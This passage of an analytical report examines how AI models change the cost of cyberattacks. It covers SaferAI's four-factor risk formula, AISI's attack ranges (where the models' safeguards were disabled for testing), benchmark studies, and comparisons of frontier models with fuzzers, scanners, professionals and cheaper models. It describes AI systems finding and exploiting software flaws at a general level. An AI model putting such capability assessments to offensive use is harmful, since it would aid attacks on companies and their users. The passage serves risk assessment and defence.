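Repeatability is the measure closest to Herley's question of how cost grows with the number of victims. If a model only saves time or improves repeatability, that suggests automation uplift. A lower skill requirement may indicate reasoning uplift if the user could not have done the task with an ordinary tool. The success rate is ambiguous, because a model may succeed more often through better ideas or through more careful repetition of old ones. Rodriguez and colleagues want to combine the measures into a "cost differential score" for each model.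 A single score would help a defender see where costs were falling fastest, but it would hide whether a task had become ten times cheaper for everyone or possible for people who could not do it before.

In March 2025 they reported results for an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model that newer ones have long since overtaken. They tested it on 50 unpublished capture-the-flag tasks from the company Pattern Labs. The model solved 11:

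| Difficulty | Solved |
|---|---|
| Simplest | 2 of 2 |
| Easy | 4 of 8 |
| Medium | 4 of 28 |
| Hard | 1 of 12 |

The model did best at operational security, which includes avoiding detection, succeeding 40 per cent of the time. It did worst at exploiting vulnerabilities, at about 6 per cent. Rodriguez and colleagues traced many failures to small errors in typing commands, and others to a habit of falling back on generic strategies or retrying failed ideas with minor changes. They judged that AI at the time mainly gave attackers speed and scale and did not enable breakthroughs.

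The scores support the second half of that judgement fairly well, since a model that solves one hard task in 12 is unlikely to transform what experts can do. There is less evidence for the first half. The tests report success rates, which cover only one of the four measures, and don't show how much faster an attacker would have worked with Gemini's help or how many more targets he could have reached. Speed and scale are still a reasonable guess, given the modest uses in the 12,000 cases.

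The test also gave the model little room to recover from mistakes. It allowed 30 interactions per task, each limited to one command, so every correction used up part of the allowance. This matters most on longer tasks, where an attacker has to try something, learn from the result and change the plan. The limit therefore probably held the model back where reasoning uplift would have been easiest to see. With a larger allowance, Gemini might have solved more tasks or just repeated failed approaches for longer.

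### What one attempt costs

Later evaluations let models run for much longer and reported what the runs cost. In early 2026 a UK estimate put one attempt at a simulated network attack at about £65. The cost of a success is the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate, so if one £65 attempt in ten works, each success costs £650. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) dates the first complete attack by a model on AISI's 32-step corporate range to April 2026. Before then, no budget was large enough to buy a success on that range. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it, which is $2,000 of labour at $100 an hour.

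By December, cost figures were available for a harder AISI range, Zero Energy, which has stronger defences and no deliberately planted route in. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives the median cost of a successful run as $168 for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which took 15.4 hours, and $429 for the slightly older GPT-6 Astra, which took 42.6. Both work out at between $10 and $11 an hour. The models formed hypotheses about the defences, tested them and devised new techniques, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. The $168 therefore paid for both labour and ideas, and we can't tell from the total how much went on each.

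A criminal should expect to pay more than this for a real attack. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, nobody was responding to alarms on the network, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The price also leaves out the costs that Herley insisted on counting, those of choosing a company worth attacking and turning control of its computers into money. Models may reduce those costs too, as the Enron experiment suggests, but Zero Energy did not test that.

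The price of a run matters only if the model can complete the task. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time AISI ran it on Zero Energy, and cheaper tokens would not have made it succeed.

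## Splitting added risk into attack volume, success rate and harm

A criminal with a capable model may attack more companies, get into a larger share of them, or do more damage once inside. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, estimate these changes separately, much as engineers do when they assess accidents at nuclear power stations. For each type of attack they multiply four numbers:

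expected harm = number of actors × attempts per actor × probability of success × harm per success

An actor can be one person or a gang, and for cyberattacks harm is measured in dollars per year. The researchers work at SaferAI, which studies AI risk management. They count actors and attempts separately because AI could bring in new attackers or let existing ones attack more often, as they explain in *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a shorter account of the method.

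An attack has to get through several steps, so its probability of success is the product of the probabilities of each step. In December 2025 Murray and colleagues applied the formula to nine kinds of cyberattack, including ransomware attacks on small companies by gangs of about ten people. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Each baseline estimate below assumes that the earlier steps have worked.

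| Step | Chance of success without AI |
|---|---|
| Getting into the network | 60% |
| Running the attackers' code | 50% |
| Gaining wider privileges | 70% |
| Moving to other machines | 65% |
| Locking the files | 80% |

Multiplied together, these come to about 11 per cent. In the baseline, about 10 such gangs each make about 200 attempts per year, so the 2,000 attempts would produce roughly 220 successes, or somewhat fewer once the easier steps are included. About 30 per cent of victims then pay.

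The product also shows where help matters most. A model that raised the success rate of the second step from 50 to 75 per cent would raise that of the whole chain from 11 to 16 per cent, whereas one that made the last step certain would raise it only to 14 per cent.

### Which factors each kind of uplift moves

Automation mainly raises the number of attempts per actor by saving time on each one, while reasoning mainly raises the probability of success by getting attackers past steps that used to stop them. Either can change the number of actors, since some people stay out of crime because they lack the skill and others because it is too much work. Either can also change the harm per success. For example, an intruder might copy more files because a script works faster, or demand a larger ransom after using a model to work out what the files contain.

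Automation and reasoning uplift correspond only loosely to attack volume, success rate and harm, partly because skilled work takes time. The experts Murray and colleagues consulted thought that a ransomware gang spends most of its time finding flaws and writing exploits. A model that could do this work would let the gang attack more companies each year, so its reasoning would increase attack volume. Speed may also improve the success rate if the intruders finish before anyone notices them, although some experts doubted that this would help against automated defences.

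The split also depends on how researchers count attempts. In several of the nine risk models, preparing for an attack always succeeds, and an attacker who cannot prepare one makes fewer attempts. An amateur who has never managed to write working malware therefore counts as making no attempts rather than as failing. If an AI model writes the malware for him, attack volume goes up.

Volume and success rate are also hard to separate in phishing, because both depend on what counts as an attempt. Suppose a criminal sends 1,000 emails and ten people click on the link. That could be 1,000 attempts with a 1 per cent success rate, or ten attempts that each began with a click. A more convincing email would raise the success rate under the first definition and the volume under the second.

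### When volume and success rise together

Even with clear definitions, the added harm does not divide neatly between the factors. The following figures are purely illustrative.

| | Attempts | Success rate | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 1,000 | 1% | 10 |
| AI doubles the attempts only | 2,000 | 1% | 20 |
| AI doubles the success rate only | 1,000 | 2% | 20 |
| AI doubles both | 2,000 | 2% | 40 |

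AI adds 30 successes in total. Extra volume alone would have added ten, as would the higher success rate alone. The remaining ten arise because the extra attempts also succeed at the higher rate.

Shapley attribution, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain, splits those last ten successes by averaging each factor's contribution over the possible orders of the changes. Whichever doubles first, the number of attempts or the success rate, adds 10 successes, and the other then adds 20. Each factor averages 15, so each gets half the credit. With all four factors of the risk formula, the average covers 24 possible orders.

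Murray and colleagues use logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition, so the order in which the factors are considered doesn't matter. Each factor's contribution is the logarithm of the ratio of its value with AI to its baseline value. They then scale the contributions so that their absolute values add up to 100 per cent, with a minus sign for any factor that fell. Suppose attempts triple and the success rate rises by half, taking successes from 10 to 45. Attempts then contribute 73 per cent and the success rate 27 per cent.

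These shares divide credit and don't measure how much a defender would gain by undoing one change. In the example where both factors double, a defence that cancelled the extra attempts would leave 1,000 attempts at a 2 per cent success rate, or 20 successes. It would prevent 20 of the 30 added successes, although volume's share is only 15. Cancelling the rise in the success rate instead would also prevent 20.

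### SaferAI's nine models

The nine attacks in the SaferAI study range from a lone amateur redirecting invoices to a national cyber unit stealing missile designs. The researchers combined types of attacker, target and method, and kept combinations that were realistic and had been common in the past. They also excluded attacks where they didn't expect AI to make a noticeable difference. A finding that AI increases the risk in most of the nine is therefore weaker evidence about cyberattacks in general than the same finding would be for a random selection.

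The figures for the no-AI baseline come from police and government reports, security companies, news coverage and past cases, and one expert reviewed each model. Some figures depend on long chains of assumptions. To estimate the number of ransomware gangs, the researchers began with about 700 people or groups who rent ransomware from its makers. They assumed that about 200 of these were gangs of the right size, and that 40 per cent of those gangs attacked small companies. Of the gangs that attacked small companies, they assumed that 40 per cent both stole and locked files, and that 29 per cent of this smaller group got in through a software flaw. This gave about 10 gangs, with a plausible range from 1 to 40.

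The baseline may also reflect a little AI use. Murray and colleagues assume that no model available to attackers in the baseline could solve even the easiest of their test tasks. Yet they note that OpenAI's GPT-4o was already solving 12.5 per cent of the tasks in one of their two benchmarks in May 2024. If criminals were using such models when the data was collected, the study would slightly understate the risk AI adds.

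To estimate the effect of AI, the researchers ran a Delphi study, in which experts make estimates separately, discuss them and then estimate again. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached agreed to take part. For every quantity, each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. This took so much work that the experts covered only the ransomware attack on small companies. According to *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, that one scenario took eight weeks and cost $10,000.

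For the other eight, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to make the estimates as five simulated specialists, including a malware analyst and a network defender. A human expert then checked the answers for implausible values. Finally, the researchers drew repeatedly from the range of estimates for each factor and multiplied the draws together, which gave a range of possible annual losses for each attack.

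### From benchmark scores to attack probabilities

The experts estimated how often a ransomware gang would, for instance, gain wider privileges on a victim's network if it used a hypothetical AI model that could solve every task in a benchmark up to a given difficulty. Murray and colleagues used two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. Cybench consists of 40 capture-the-flag tasks, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench uses real flaws that companies had paid people for reporting.

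Each factor depended on only one of the two benchmarks. BountyBench generally informed the factors involving real software, and Cybench informed those involving cryptography or creative use of tools. Neither tests whether a model can deceive an employee or negotiate a ransom. The experts disagreed sharply over whether a model that was good at hacking would also be good at getting victims to pay.

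The researchers also had to convert actual scores into a single level of difficulty, which lost some information about skill. The best system with BountyBench results had found five flaws, in tasks they ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty out of 47. Those ranks add up to 113. The ranks of the 14 easiest tasks total 105, the closest sum that does not exceed 113, so the researchers treated the system as if it could solve those 14 and nothing harder. They admit the procedure is imperfect. It discards the three hardest successes, which are the best evidence in the set that the system could do something unusual.

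The study compares the baseline with two levels of AI. One represents the best systems of late 2025. The other is a hypothetical model that can reliably solve all the tasks. By July 2026, models had come close to that on Cybench, scoring about 93 per cent.

### What the nine models showed

With late-2025 AI, expected harm rose above the baseline in seven of the nine models.

| Attacker | Attack | Expected harm | Success rate |
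|---|---|---|---|
| Lone amateur | Phishing and altered invoices | Higher | Higher |
| One to three criminals | Data theft using bought logins | Higher | Not higher |
| One to three criminals | Phishing for logins to sell | Higher | Higher |
| Gang of about ten | Denial of service | Higher | Higher |
| Gang of about ten | Ransomware, small company | Higher | Higher |
| Gang of about ten | Ransomware, large company | Lower | Higher |
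| Leading national cyber unit | Sabotage, smaller power company | Higher | Higher |
| Leading national cyber unit | Sabotage, large power company | Higher | Higher |
| Top national cyber unit | Espionage against an arms maker | Lower | Not higher |

Harm increased most for the amateur's phishing. The simulated experts thought that existing models already helped research victims and write them personal messages.

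The two decreases are probably not real effects. The simulated experts did argue that AI tools could mislead a skilled team or slow it down, but Murray and colleagues also found a statistical cause. The simulated experts often gave ranges that were narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's. If most ransoms are around $1 million but a few are $20 million, the average is well above $1 million. An estimator who keeps $1 million as the most likely figure but forgets the rare large payments will report a lower average, even though the attacks have not changed.

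The study reports three kinds of uplift separately. Efficacy uplift is the probability of success with AI divided by the baseline probability. It was above 1 in seven models and generally grew with a more capable model. Volume uplift makes the same comparison for the total number of attacks:

volume uplift = (actors × attempts per actor, with AI) / (actors × attempts per actor, baseline)

In the illustrative example above, both ratios are 2. The study found the largest volume uplift for the amateur's phishing and for data theft with bought logins. The data theft comes closest to pure automation uplift, because the thieves attack more often but their success rate doesn't rise. Volume fell for espionage, probably for the same reasons that harm fell.

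Target uplift has no formula, so the researchers looked for it by comparing attacks on small and large victims. In the ransomware models, AI increased the number of gangs attacking small companies but hardly changed the number attacking large ones, so there was no clear sign that gangs were moving to better-defended victims. The results for power companies were mixed. More attackers targeted large companies, especially with the most capable AI, but successful attacks increased less against large companies than against small ones.

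No single factor dominated across the nine models, and one that explained most of the increase in one model could matter little or even fall in another. Attempts per actor, the factor most closely tied to automation, was never the largest contributor. The simulated experts reasoned that frequent attacks attract the police and require more infrastructure, neither of which an AI model can easily fix.

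That finding may partly reflect the use of simulated experts. On the one attack that both groups assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human experts' on average and always within 15 per cent. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of actors or the cost of an attack, were up to 70 per cent lower. If their quantity estimates were similarly low for the other attacks, the study may understate how much volume contributes to the added risk.

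The human experts also disagreed far more about quantities than about probabilities, and their disagreement over quantities widened as the imagined model became more capable. This is partly because a probability cannot exceed 100 per cent, while the number of attacks has no upper limit. But the experts also disagreed about how criminals behave, which a better hacking benchmark would not settle. Some expected newcomers to start their own operations with old, freely available ransomware code. Others replied that the main barrier for newcomers is getting established gangs to accept them, and that LockBit, once the largest ransomware operation, had asked for a deposit of one bitcoin.

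Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers and consider the results more useful for comparisons, such as which attacks or steps to address first. For ransomware against small companies, for example, the human experts' estimates suggest that late-2025 AI helped most with gaining wider privileges. As a result, moving to other machines became the harder of the two steps, according to *Quantitative AI risk assessment*. A company with limited money might therefore start by separating its accounting computers from the rest of its network.

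### When one factor changes another

The SaferAI models treat the factors as independent and assume that defences stay the same. In the comments on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a reader objected that attacks would multiply once they became profitable and that defenders would spend more as their losses grew. The SaferAI team agreed that the static models were probably the method's biggest drawback.

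The first of these effects is a serious problem for separating the two kinds of uplift. Suppose a model in the illustrative example doubles the success rate and does nothing else. The attack now earns twice as much per attempt, so existing criminals make twice as many attempts by hand. Shapley attribution would still attribute 15 of the 30 added successes to volume, even though nothing was automated. This could easily happen in practice, because Herley's condition for a profitable attack depends on the average gain, which rises with the success rate.

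The reader also suggested asking experts to estimate the total damage directly, so that their estimates could account for such effects. The SaferAI team replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that a single total would not show where the risk came from. Both points are reasonable, but narrow answers help only if the formula that combines them is right. The team would like to try both methods and compare them.

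The method also works poorly for attacks that nobody makes today. Murray and colleagues give the example of amateurs attacking the control systems of a uranium-processing plant. The baseline number of attempts is zero, so calculating volume uplift would require dividing by zero, and the experts would have no existing figure to adjust. The method therefore leaves out some of the clearest potential cases of reasoning uplift.

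GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* examines a rare type of attack, destructive worms like WannaCry, and considers separately how many people could carry one out and how many would want to. It identifies the main obstacle as developing an exploit that works on widely used software without any action by the victim. It concludes that if AI allowed a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to develop such exploits, the added damage could plausibly run to billions of dollars a year. In a small pilot survey of security experts and forecasters, the median estimate of total annual damage from these worms rose two- to fivefold if the capability became widely available.

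A worm is also hard to fit into the four-factor formula. If its launch counts as one successful attack, all the automated spreading counts toward harm per success and none of it toward volume. The exploit would be new, but the worm would spread as automatically as Mirai did in 2016.

### A calculation that leaves out part of the gain

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses a shorter version of the formula to compare AI companies' safety rules. It combines actors and attempts into one number for volume, then multiplies it by the probability of success and the harm per success. In the main calculation, published in July 2026, AI changes the volume and the success rate but not the harm per success, and defenders gain nothing from AI.

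Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a plausible range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divide this among ten types of attack and five tiers of attacker. They estimate that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, would add $67.9 billion a year in harm, including $49.65 billion from the two least skilled tiers.

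Phishing for passwords is the largest item. The baseline has 80 million attempts a year, a 10 per cent success rate and $10,000 of harm per success. AI adds 20 per cent more attempts, and these succeed 12 per cent of the time:

16 million × 0.12 × $10,000 = $19.2 billion

Anterola and colleagues apply the higher success rate only to the added attempts, so the original 80 million still succeed 10 per cent of the time. But people who were already sending phishing emails could use the model too. If the existing attempts also succeeded 12 per cent of the time, phishing would cause another $16 billion of harm.

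The omission has a large effect on the split between volume and success. Applying the same arithmetic to all six types of attack in the three lower tiers gives:

| Source of added harm | Billions of dollars a year | In the published total? |
|---|---|---|
| Extra attempts at the old success rate | 55.25 | Yes |
| Higher success rate on the extra attempts | 12.4 | Yes |
| Higher success rate on the existing attempts | 96.5 | No |

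The last figure illustrates the high end, since many existing attackers might not use the model or might gain less from it. Still, the published total is weak evidence that AI mostly adds volume, because the method largely built in that result.

The large share from unskilled attackers is also an assumption. Anterola and colleagues chose the figures for the ten types of attack to add up to $500 billion, and they say the dominance of the two lower tiers is a modelling choice. They add that defensive AI is most mature against these attacks. If it prevented half of the added harm in those tiers, the total added harm would fall to about $43 billion.

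The calculation uses test evidence only for the success rate of attacks on large companies, which it sets at 60 per cent because Mythos Preview completed AISI's 32-step corporate range in 6 of 10 attempts. Multiplying SaferAI's estimates for the separate steps gives about 8 per cent for what is meant to be the same rate. Anterola and colleagues leave this sevenfold gap as an open question. One likely reason is that the two figures describe different attacks, since SaferAI's experts had ransomware gangs and real small companies in mind, whereas the range is a fixed simulation.

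Their firmest conclusion is about public access. Even if the global cost of cybercrime were at the bottom of the range, the added harm would be $13.6 billion, well above the $1 billion they use as a reference, taken from a California AI law. To bring the harm below that reference in the central case, a company's safeguards would have to cut effective exposure to about 1.5 per cent of what public access allows. They present this as a target for auditors to check, and do not claim that any existing safeguards achieve it.

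On the same assumptions, a model that never completed the range would still add about $49.9 billion, so the dollar total is little help in judging whether a model has gained a new skill. Anterola and colleagues therefore base their proposed minimum threshold on the range. Companies would have to strengthen their safeguards once a model could complete it at a rate distinguishable from zero, with the token budget and number of attempts fixed in advance. That threshold would detect the ability to carry out a long intrusion from start to finish, but most of the harm in their calculation comes from phishing, invoice fraud and other attacks that don't require that ability.

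## Comparing frontier models with scanners, fuzzers, smaller models and experts

Researchers can look for new skill more directly by giving the same task to a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, and to the alternatives an attacker could use instead, such as a conventional program, a smaller model or a hired expert. If one of these does equally well, the frontier model adds at most speed or convenience. If one fails, its failure rules out only one explanation for the frontier model's success.

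| Alternative | What its failure rules out | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability scanner, a program that checks systems for known kinds of flaw | An existing automatic check would have been enough | A person with a search engine could have done it |
| Fuzzer, a program that feeds software huge numbers of random inputs | Trial and error would have been enough | A skilled person reading the code could have done it |
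| Smaller or older model | Any language model would have been enough | The smaller model needed more attempts or better instructions |
| Professional | An expert hired for the same few hours would have been enough | The expert needed more time |

### Scanners and the one-day flaws of 2024

The best-known comparison with scanners dates from April 2024, so its models are long out of date. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) collected 15 published flaws in open-source software and wrote a simple agent, which they ran with ten language models in turn. The agent had a web browser, web search, a command line and the published description of each flaw.

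With GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, the agent exploited 13 of the 15 flaws (87 per cent) in at least one of five tries. The success rate for a single try was 40 per cent. The other nine models and two widely used open-source scanners all scored zero.

The scanners' score of zero is less informative than it seems. Fang and colleagues never ran the scanners on several of the flaws, because those flaws were in software the scanners could not examine, such as Python packages. The test also required exploiting the flaws, which Fang and colleagues note the scanners can't do by themselves.

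When Fang and colleagues withheld the descriptions, GPT-4's score fell to one flaw in 15. It identified the right flaw in five cases but exploited only one of them. The descriptions seem to have given it more than the flaw's location. If location were all it needed, it should have exploited most of the five flaws it identified itself. Fang and colleagues instead concluded that finding a flaw is harder than exploiting it.

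In *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), the security researcher Chris Rohlf found public exploits for 11 of the flaws, most of them only a few lines long and all linked from the official US database entries. Fang and colleagues had included 11 flaws published after GPT-4's training data ended, so that it could not have memorised them, but the agent had web search and could have looked up the exploits. When Rohlf gave GPT-4 the description of one flaw but no web access, it failed because the description left out a detail that the public exploits contain. He warned against confusing "things AI can do with things we can only do with AI".

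Rohlf showed that the agent could have copied the exploits, but did not establish that it had. Fang and colleagues published neither their code nor the agent's output, and OpenAI had asked them not to release the prompts, so outsiders could not check whether it had. The other nine models ran in the same kind of agent and failed every time, so GPT-4 could at least use what it found. The study should also have tested the agent with the descriptions but without web search.

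Even without that test, the study's cost estimate suggests automation uplift for a skilled attacker, because the saving is on work that experts could already do. Fang and colleagues assumed that an expert would need about 30 minutes per flaw, at a cost of $25, compared with $8.80 for GPT-4.

A more recent experiment makes copying a less likely explanation. Firefox's developers publish security fixes in the browser's source code before users receive the update. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A public exploit is much less likely to exist at that stage, so the model probably had to work back from the fix to the flaw. Experts can do this too, but at roughly $1,000 each time, an attacker could afford to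 do it for every release.

### Professionals on a university network

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), most of them at Stanford, paid ten professionals $2,000 each to look for flaws in a large university's computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines in use. They gave the same task to several existing AI agents and two versions of their own agent, ARTEMIS. They scored each valid finding for technical difficulty and for the harm an attacker could do with it.

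| Rank | Participant | Reports | Valid | Score | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 | |
| 2 | ARTEMIS with several models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 | $59 |
| 3 | Second-best professional | 8 | 100% | 90.0 | |
| 7 | ARTEMIS with GPT-5 only | 11 | 55% | 53.2 | $18 |
| 11 | Best of the other agents | 7 | 57% | 38.6 | |

Lin and colleagues estimate that a professional costs about $60 an hour and emphasize that ARTEMIS costs $18. But the $18 version came seventh, and almost half its reports were wrong, while eight of the ten professionals made no false reports. The version that beat nine of the ten professionals cost almost as much as they did.

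All the professionals began with automated scans, so the study compared ARTEMIS with people who already had conventional tools, which is a much stronger baseline than a scanner alone. The better version of ARTEMIS also did well on difficult flaws. It ranked third for technical difficulty, so its results didn't come only from easy flaws that the professionals had thought too minor to pursue.

Some of ARTEMIS's advantage came from automation. When a scan turned up something interesting, ARTEMIS sent a sub-agent to investigate while it carried on, and at one point it had eight sub-agents working simultaneously. By contrast, one of the best professionals noticed a vulnerable server but never went back to it.

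In one case, ARTEMIS succeeded where all ten people failed. An old server had a flaw that most of them had found on a newer machine, but they gave up when modern browsers refused to open the server's page. ARTEMIS avoided this problem because it worked from a command line. Any of the ten people could have done the same, so the score of one success against ten failures does not show reasoning uplift.

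By contrast, eight of the professionals found a flaw that people could reach by clicking through a web page. ARTEMIS, which could not use a graphical interface, missed it, reported minor problems on the same system and moved on. Lin and colleagues later gave the GPT-5 version hints about four flaws it had missed, including this one, and it found each of them at least once. They concluded that ARTEMIS had more trouble recognising where an attack was possible than carrying it out.

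The university's IT staff knew about the test and let through actions they would normally have blocked, which made it easier for everyone who took part. The professionals worked for about ten hours, whereas a commercial test usually lasts one or two weeks. There were only ten of them, so the researchers could not test the differences statistically. The ranking is even weaker evidence about current models, since GPT-5 was already old by the end of 2026. It also compares an agent with a person, although an attacker may well use both.

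### Flaws that years of fuzzing missed

A fuzzer generates random or slightly altered inputs, runs a program on each one and records the crashes. It doesn't need to understand the program, so if a fuzzer could have found a flaw, an attacker needed only computing time to find it.

In April 2026, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues described in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* what Anthropic's new model had found in heavily fuzzed software. They chose zero-days because a model can't have memorised a flaw that nobody knew about. They also cut the model off from the internet so it couldn't look up answers. Each run began with little more than a request to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, identified possible flaws, and ran the program to check them.

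One of the flaws was in FFmpeg, which nearly every large video service uses. It had been there for 16 years, even though FFmpeg is a popular target for fuzzing researchers, who have written whole papers on testing such software. The flaw appears only when a video has an internal structure that no normal video has. Random changes to ordinary files would almost never produce that structure, but someone reading the code can see that one number may become too large for the space reserved for it.

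Another flaw, in the operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and allowed an outsider to crash the machine. Anthropic's roughly 1,000 runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues say that the $50 figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody knew beforehand which run would succeed.

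These discoveries are good evidence that the model did something other than trial and error, but they don't show that it is better than a fuzzer overall. Developers had already fixed most of the bugs that fuzzers could easily find, so most new finds were bound to be bugs that fuzzers had missed. A fuzzer built on a new principle would have had the same advantage. Anthropic also didn't run a fuzzer alongside the model with an equal budget.

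*LLM-Based Invariant Testing for Software Functional Bugs* (2026) reports a smaller but fairer comparison. The researchers' own tool, which uses a language model to write tests, and OSS-Fuzz, a widely used fuzzing service, each had three hours on a set of software libraries. The researchers' tool reached more of the code in most of the libraries, partly because the model had learned what valid input looks like. The fuzzer did better in two libraries with a lot of code for handling damaged input. However, three hours is a short time for a fuzzer, and a tool can reach code without finding the flaws in it.

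Fuzzers have a more lasting weakness with logic flaws, in which a program runs without crashing but does the wrong thing. *Agentic Fuzzing* (2026) notes that even good fuzzers still struggle with flaws that can only be found by understanding what the code means. More computing time would not help much, because the fuzzer cannot detect that anything went wrong.

In practice, people use models and conventional tools together, which makes it harder to tell what the model contributed. *Large Language Models at the Intersection of Software Engineering and Software Security* (2026) warns that when a model assists a fuzzer, researchers have to separate the model's contribution from the fuzzer's. Mythos Preview also had help from a conventional program that checked whether suspected memory errors were real, so the model could suggest possible errors without having to be right every time.

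An attacker may also gain little from a remarkable discovery. For example, Anthropic judged that the FFmpeg flaw would be hard to exploit. The most direct sign of reasoning uplift in its account is an anecdote about Anthropic engineers with no formal security training, who asked the model to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. They probably could not have written one themselves, but they worked at the company that built the model, and nobody measured what similar engineers could do without it.

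### The reply from AISLE

If a much cheaper model could have found the same flaws, Mythos Preview would have added little to what attackers already had. Stanislav Fort, founder of AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding and repairing flaws, argued this within days of the announcement. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, he showed eight small or cheap models the relevant code for two of Anthropic's examples. All eight recognised a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. The smallest model uses 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens.

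The OpenBSD flaw was much harder. One of the eight models explained it fully and another partly, while a third called the code robust. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, a review of the dispute by a former penetration tester, points out that the question also helped the models by directing them to the exact arithmetic that causes the flaw.

Fort acknowledged that he had given the models the vulnerable function, often with hints, and called the results an upper bound on what they would do in a fully autonomous search. He argued that the system matters more than the model because a well-designed system can narrow the search before the model sees any code.

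A reader then questioned the eight-out-of-eight result because one of the models had also reported a flaw in the repaired FreeBSD code. Fort tested six models three times each on the repaired code, and 12 of the 18 answers were false alarms. A model that calls all code vulnerable will catch every flaw, but it is useless because its answers don't separate flawed code from sound code. If a model wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the roughly 35,000 files in FreeBSD's kernel, the core of the operating system, somebody would have to check about 350 false alarms.

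*Needles and haystacks* (2026), by Semgrep, which also sells tools for finding flaws, removed most of the help and gave five models the whole file containing each flaw. Three were leading closed models of early 2026, including Anthropic's previous flagship, Claude Opus 4.6. Each model had eight tries per flaw, or 80 in all, and none gave a fully correct answer. In three tries, a model listed the right function first and explained part of the problem.

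When Semgrep narrowed the task to the single function, the three closed models recognised the FreeBSD flaw in all 24 tries. They still had trouble with the OpenBSD flaw. Opus 4.6 explained it completely in one of eight tries, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro never did.

Semgrep's test supports the view that finding the right code is the harder part, though even this test made the search easier by supplying the right file. It doesn't establish how far ahead Mythos Preview was, because Anthropic does not say how many of its 1,000 OpenBSD runs looked at that file. It is therefore unclear whether eight tries were a fair comparison.

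### Searching everywhere with a cheap model

Fort's next experiment, described in *System Over Model*, used a simple program that does not need to be told where to look. It sends every file to a cheap model, asks for flaws, and then asks several times whether each suspected flaw is real. In a trial on the file with the FreeBSD flaw, six models found it in 13 of 18 runs. On the repaired version, they raised one false alarm in 18 runs, far fewer than before, which supports Fort's point about the importance of the system.

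He then ran the program on the entire FreeBSD kernel, about 7.5 million lines of code, using OpenAI's smallest model at the time. Hundreds of reports passed the program's checks. Fort and his colleagues examined the top 30 to 40 and found several real defects. One was a memory error about 26 years old, and FreeBSD's security team was still assessing its severity. Computing for the whole project cost less than $100, not counting the time people spent sorting the reports.

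An independent retest, clearbluejar's *System Over Model, Tested*, reports weaker results from running the program on about 50 FreeBSD files with two small open-weight models. Both models missed the known flaw on the first run, and one invented a safety check that the code does not contain and concluded that the code was safe. On repeated runs, both found the flaw most of the time. False alarms were a more persistent problem. Of the 30 reports that survived one full run, only one described a real defect, and it was not the known flaw. Adding a step in which the model checked whether an attacker could reach each supposed flaw reduced the 30 reports to five.

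For simple flaws, then, a cheap model that reads all the code and a person who sorts the results can find some of what Mythos Preview finds. For an attacker who already has both, Mythos Preview mostly saves time rather than adding skill. Fort's second article does not report finding the OpenBSD flaw this way, and Fort expects the program to miss many of the more complex flaws that AISLE's full system has found.

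The models differ more clearly in building exploits. Fort asked the small models how they would get around an obstacle that Mythos Preview had overcome in its FreeBSD exploit. Several suggested plausible approaches, but none suggested Mythos Preview's solution, and nobody tested the approaches. Fort accepted that this kind of invention may be what sets the stronger model apart.

Anthropic's comparison with its own older model supports the same conclusion. Opus 4.6 had produced only two working exploits in several hundred attempts on known flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* reports that, on an outside test of 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, Mythos Preview achieved full control in 16 to 18 cases and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in one or two. A gap that wide is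 hard to explain by persistence, although the same review notes that GPT-5.5 is much cheaper to run and better value for most work.

Results on real projects were mixed. A Mythos Preview scan of the data-transfer program curl found one minor vulnerability, after other AI tools had already found a dozen or more. Curl's maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, called the model "an amazingly successful marketing stunt". Firefox's developers fixed 423 security flaws in April 2026 and credited Mythos Preview with 271 of them. New flaws were hard to find in curl because it is small and exceptionally well checked. Firefox is much larger, and its results are probably a better guide to most complex software.

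Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* objects that Anthropic never said how often the model flagged sound code before anyone filtered the results. Anthropic reported that experts agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 per cent of 198 reviewed cases, but that figure covers only the reports Anthropic had chosen to send for review. The missing rate matters a great deal for an attacker with no security training, who could not tell a real flaw from a false alarm.

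### Models of autumn 2026

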